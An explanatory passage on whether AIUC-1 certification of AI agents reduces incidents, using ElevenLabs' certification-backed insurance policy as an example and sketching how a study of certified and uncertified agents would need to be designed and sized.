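Insurance is at most indirect evidence that certification works, because an insurer can make money on a risky system if it charges enough or limits what it covers. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the voice company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. Certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks, but that number doesn't show how many succeeded or how the agents later performed with real customers.

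To find out whether certification helps, researchers would have to compare incidents per million conversations for certified and uncertified agents that do similar work. A simple comparison could mislead in either direction. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, which would make certified agents look safer even if the process changed nothing. Certified companies may also keep better logs and record incidents that others miss, which would make their agents look less safe.

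The study would have to be large because serious incidents are probably rare. Suppose 4% of uncertified companies had a serious incident each year, and certification cut that to 2%. Researchers would need about 1,100 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. A standard that first appeared in mid-2025 is unlikely to have that many certified companies yet. Researchers could get an earlier indication by running the same attacks against agents before and after certification, using testers who don't know which agents have passed.
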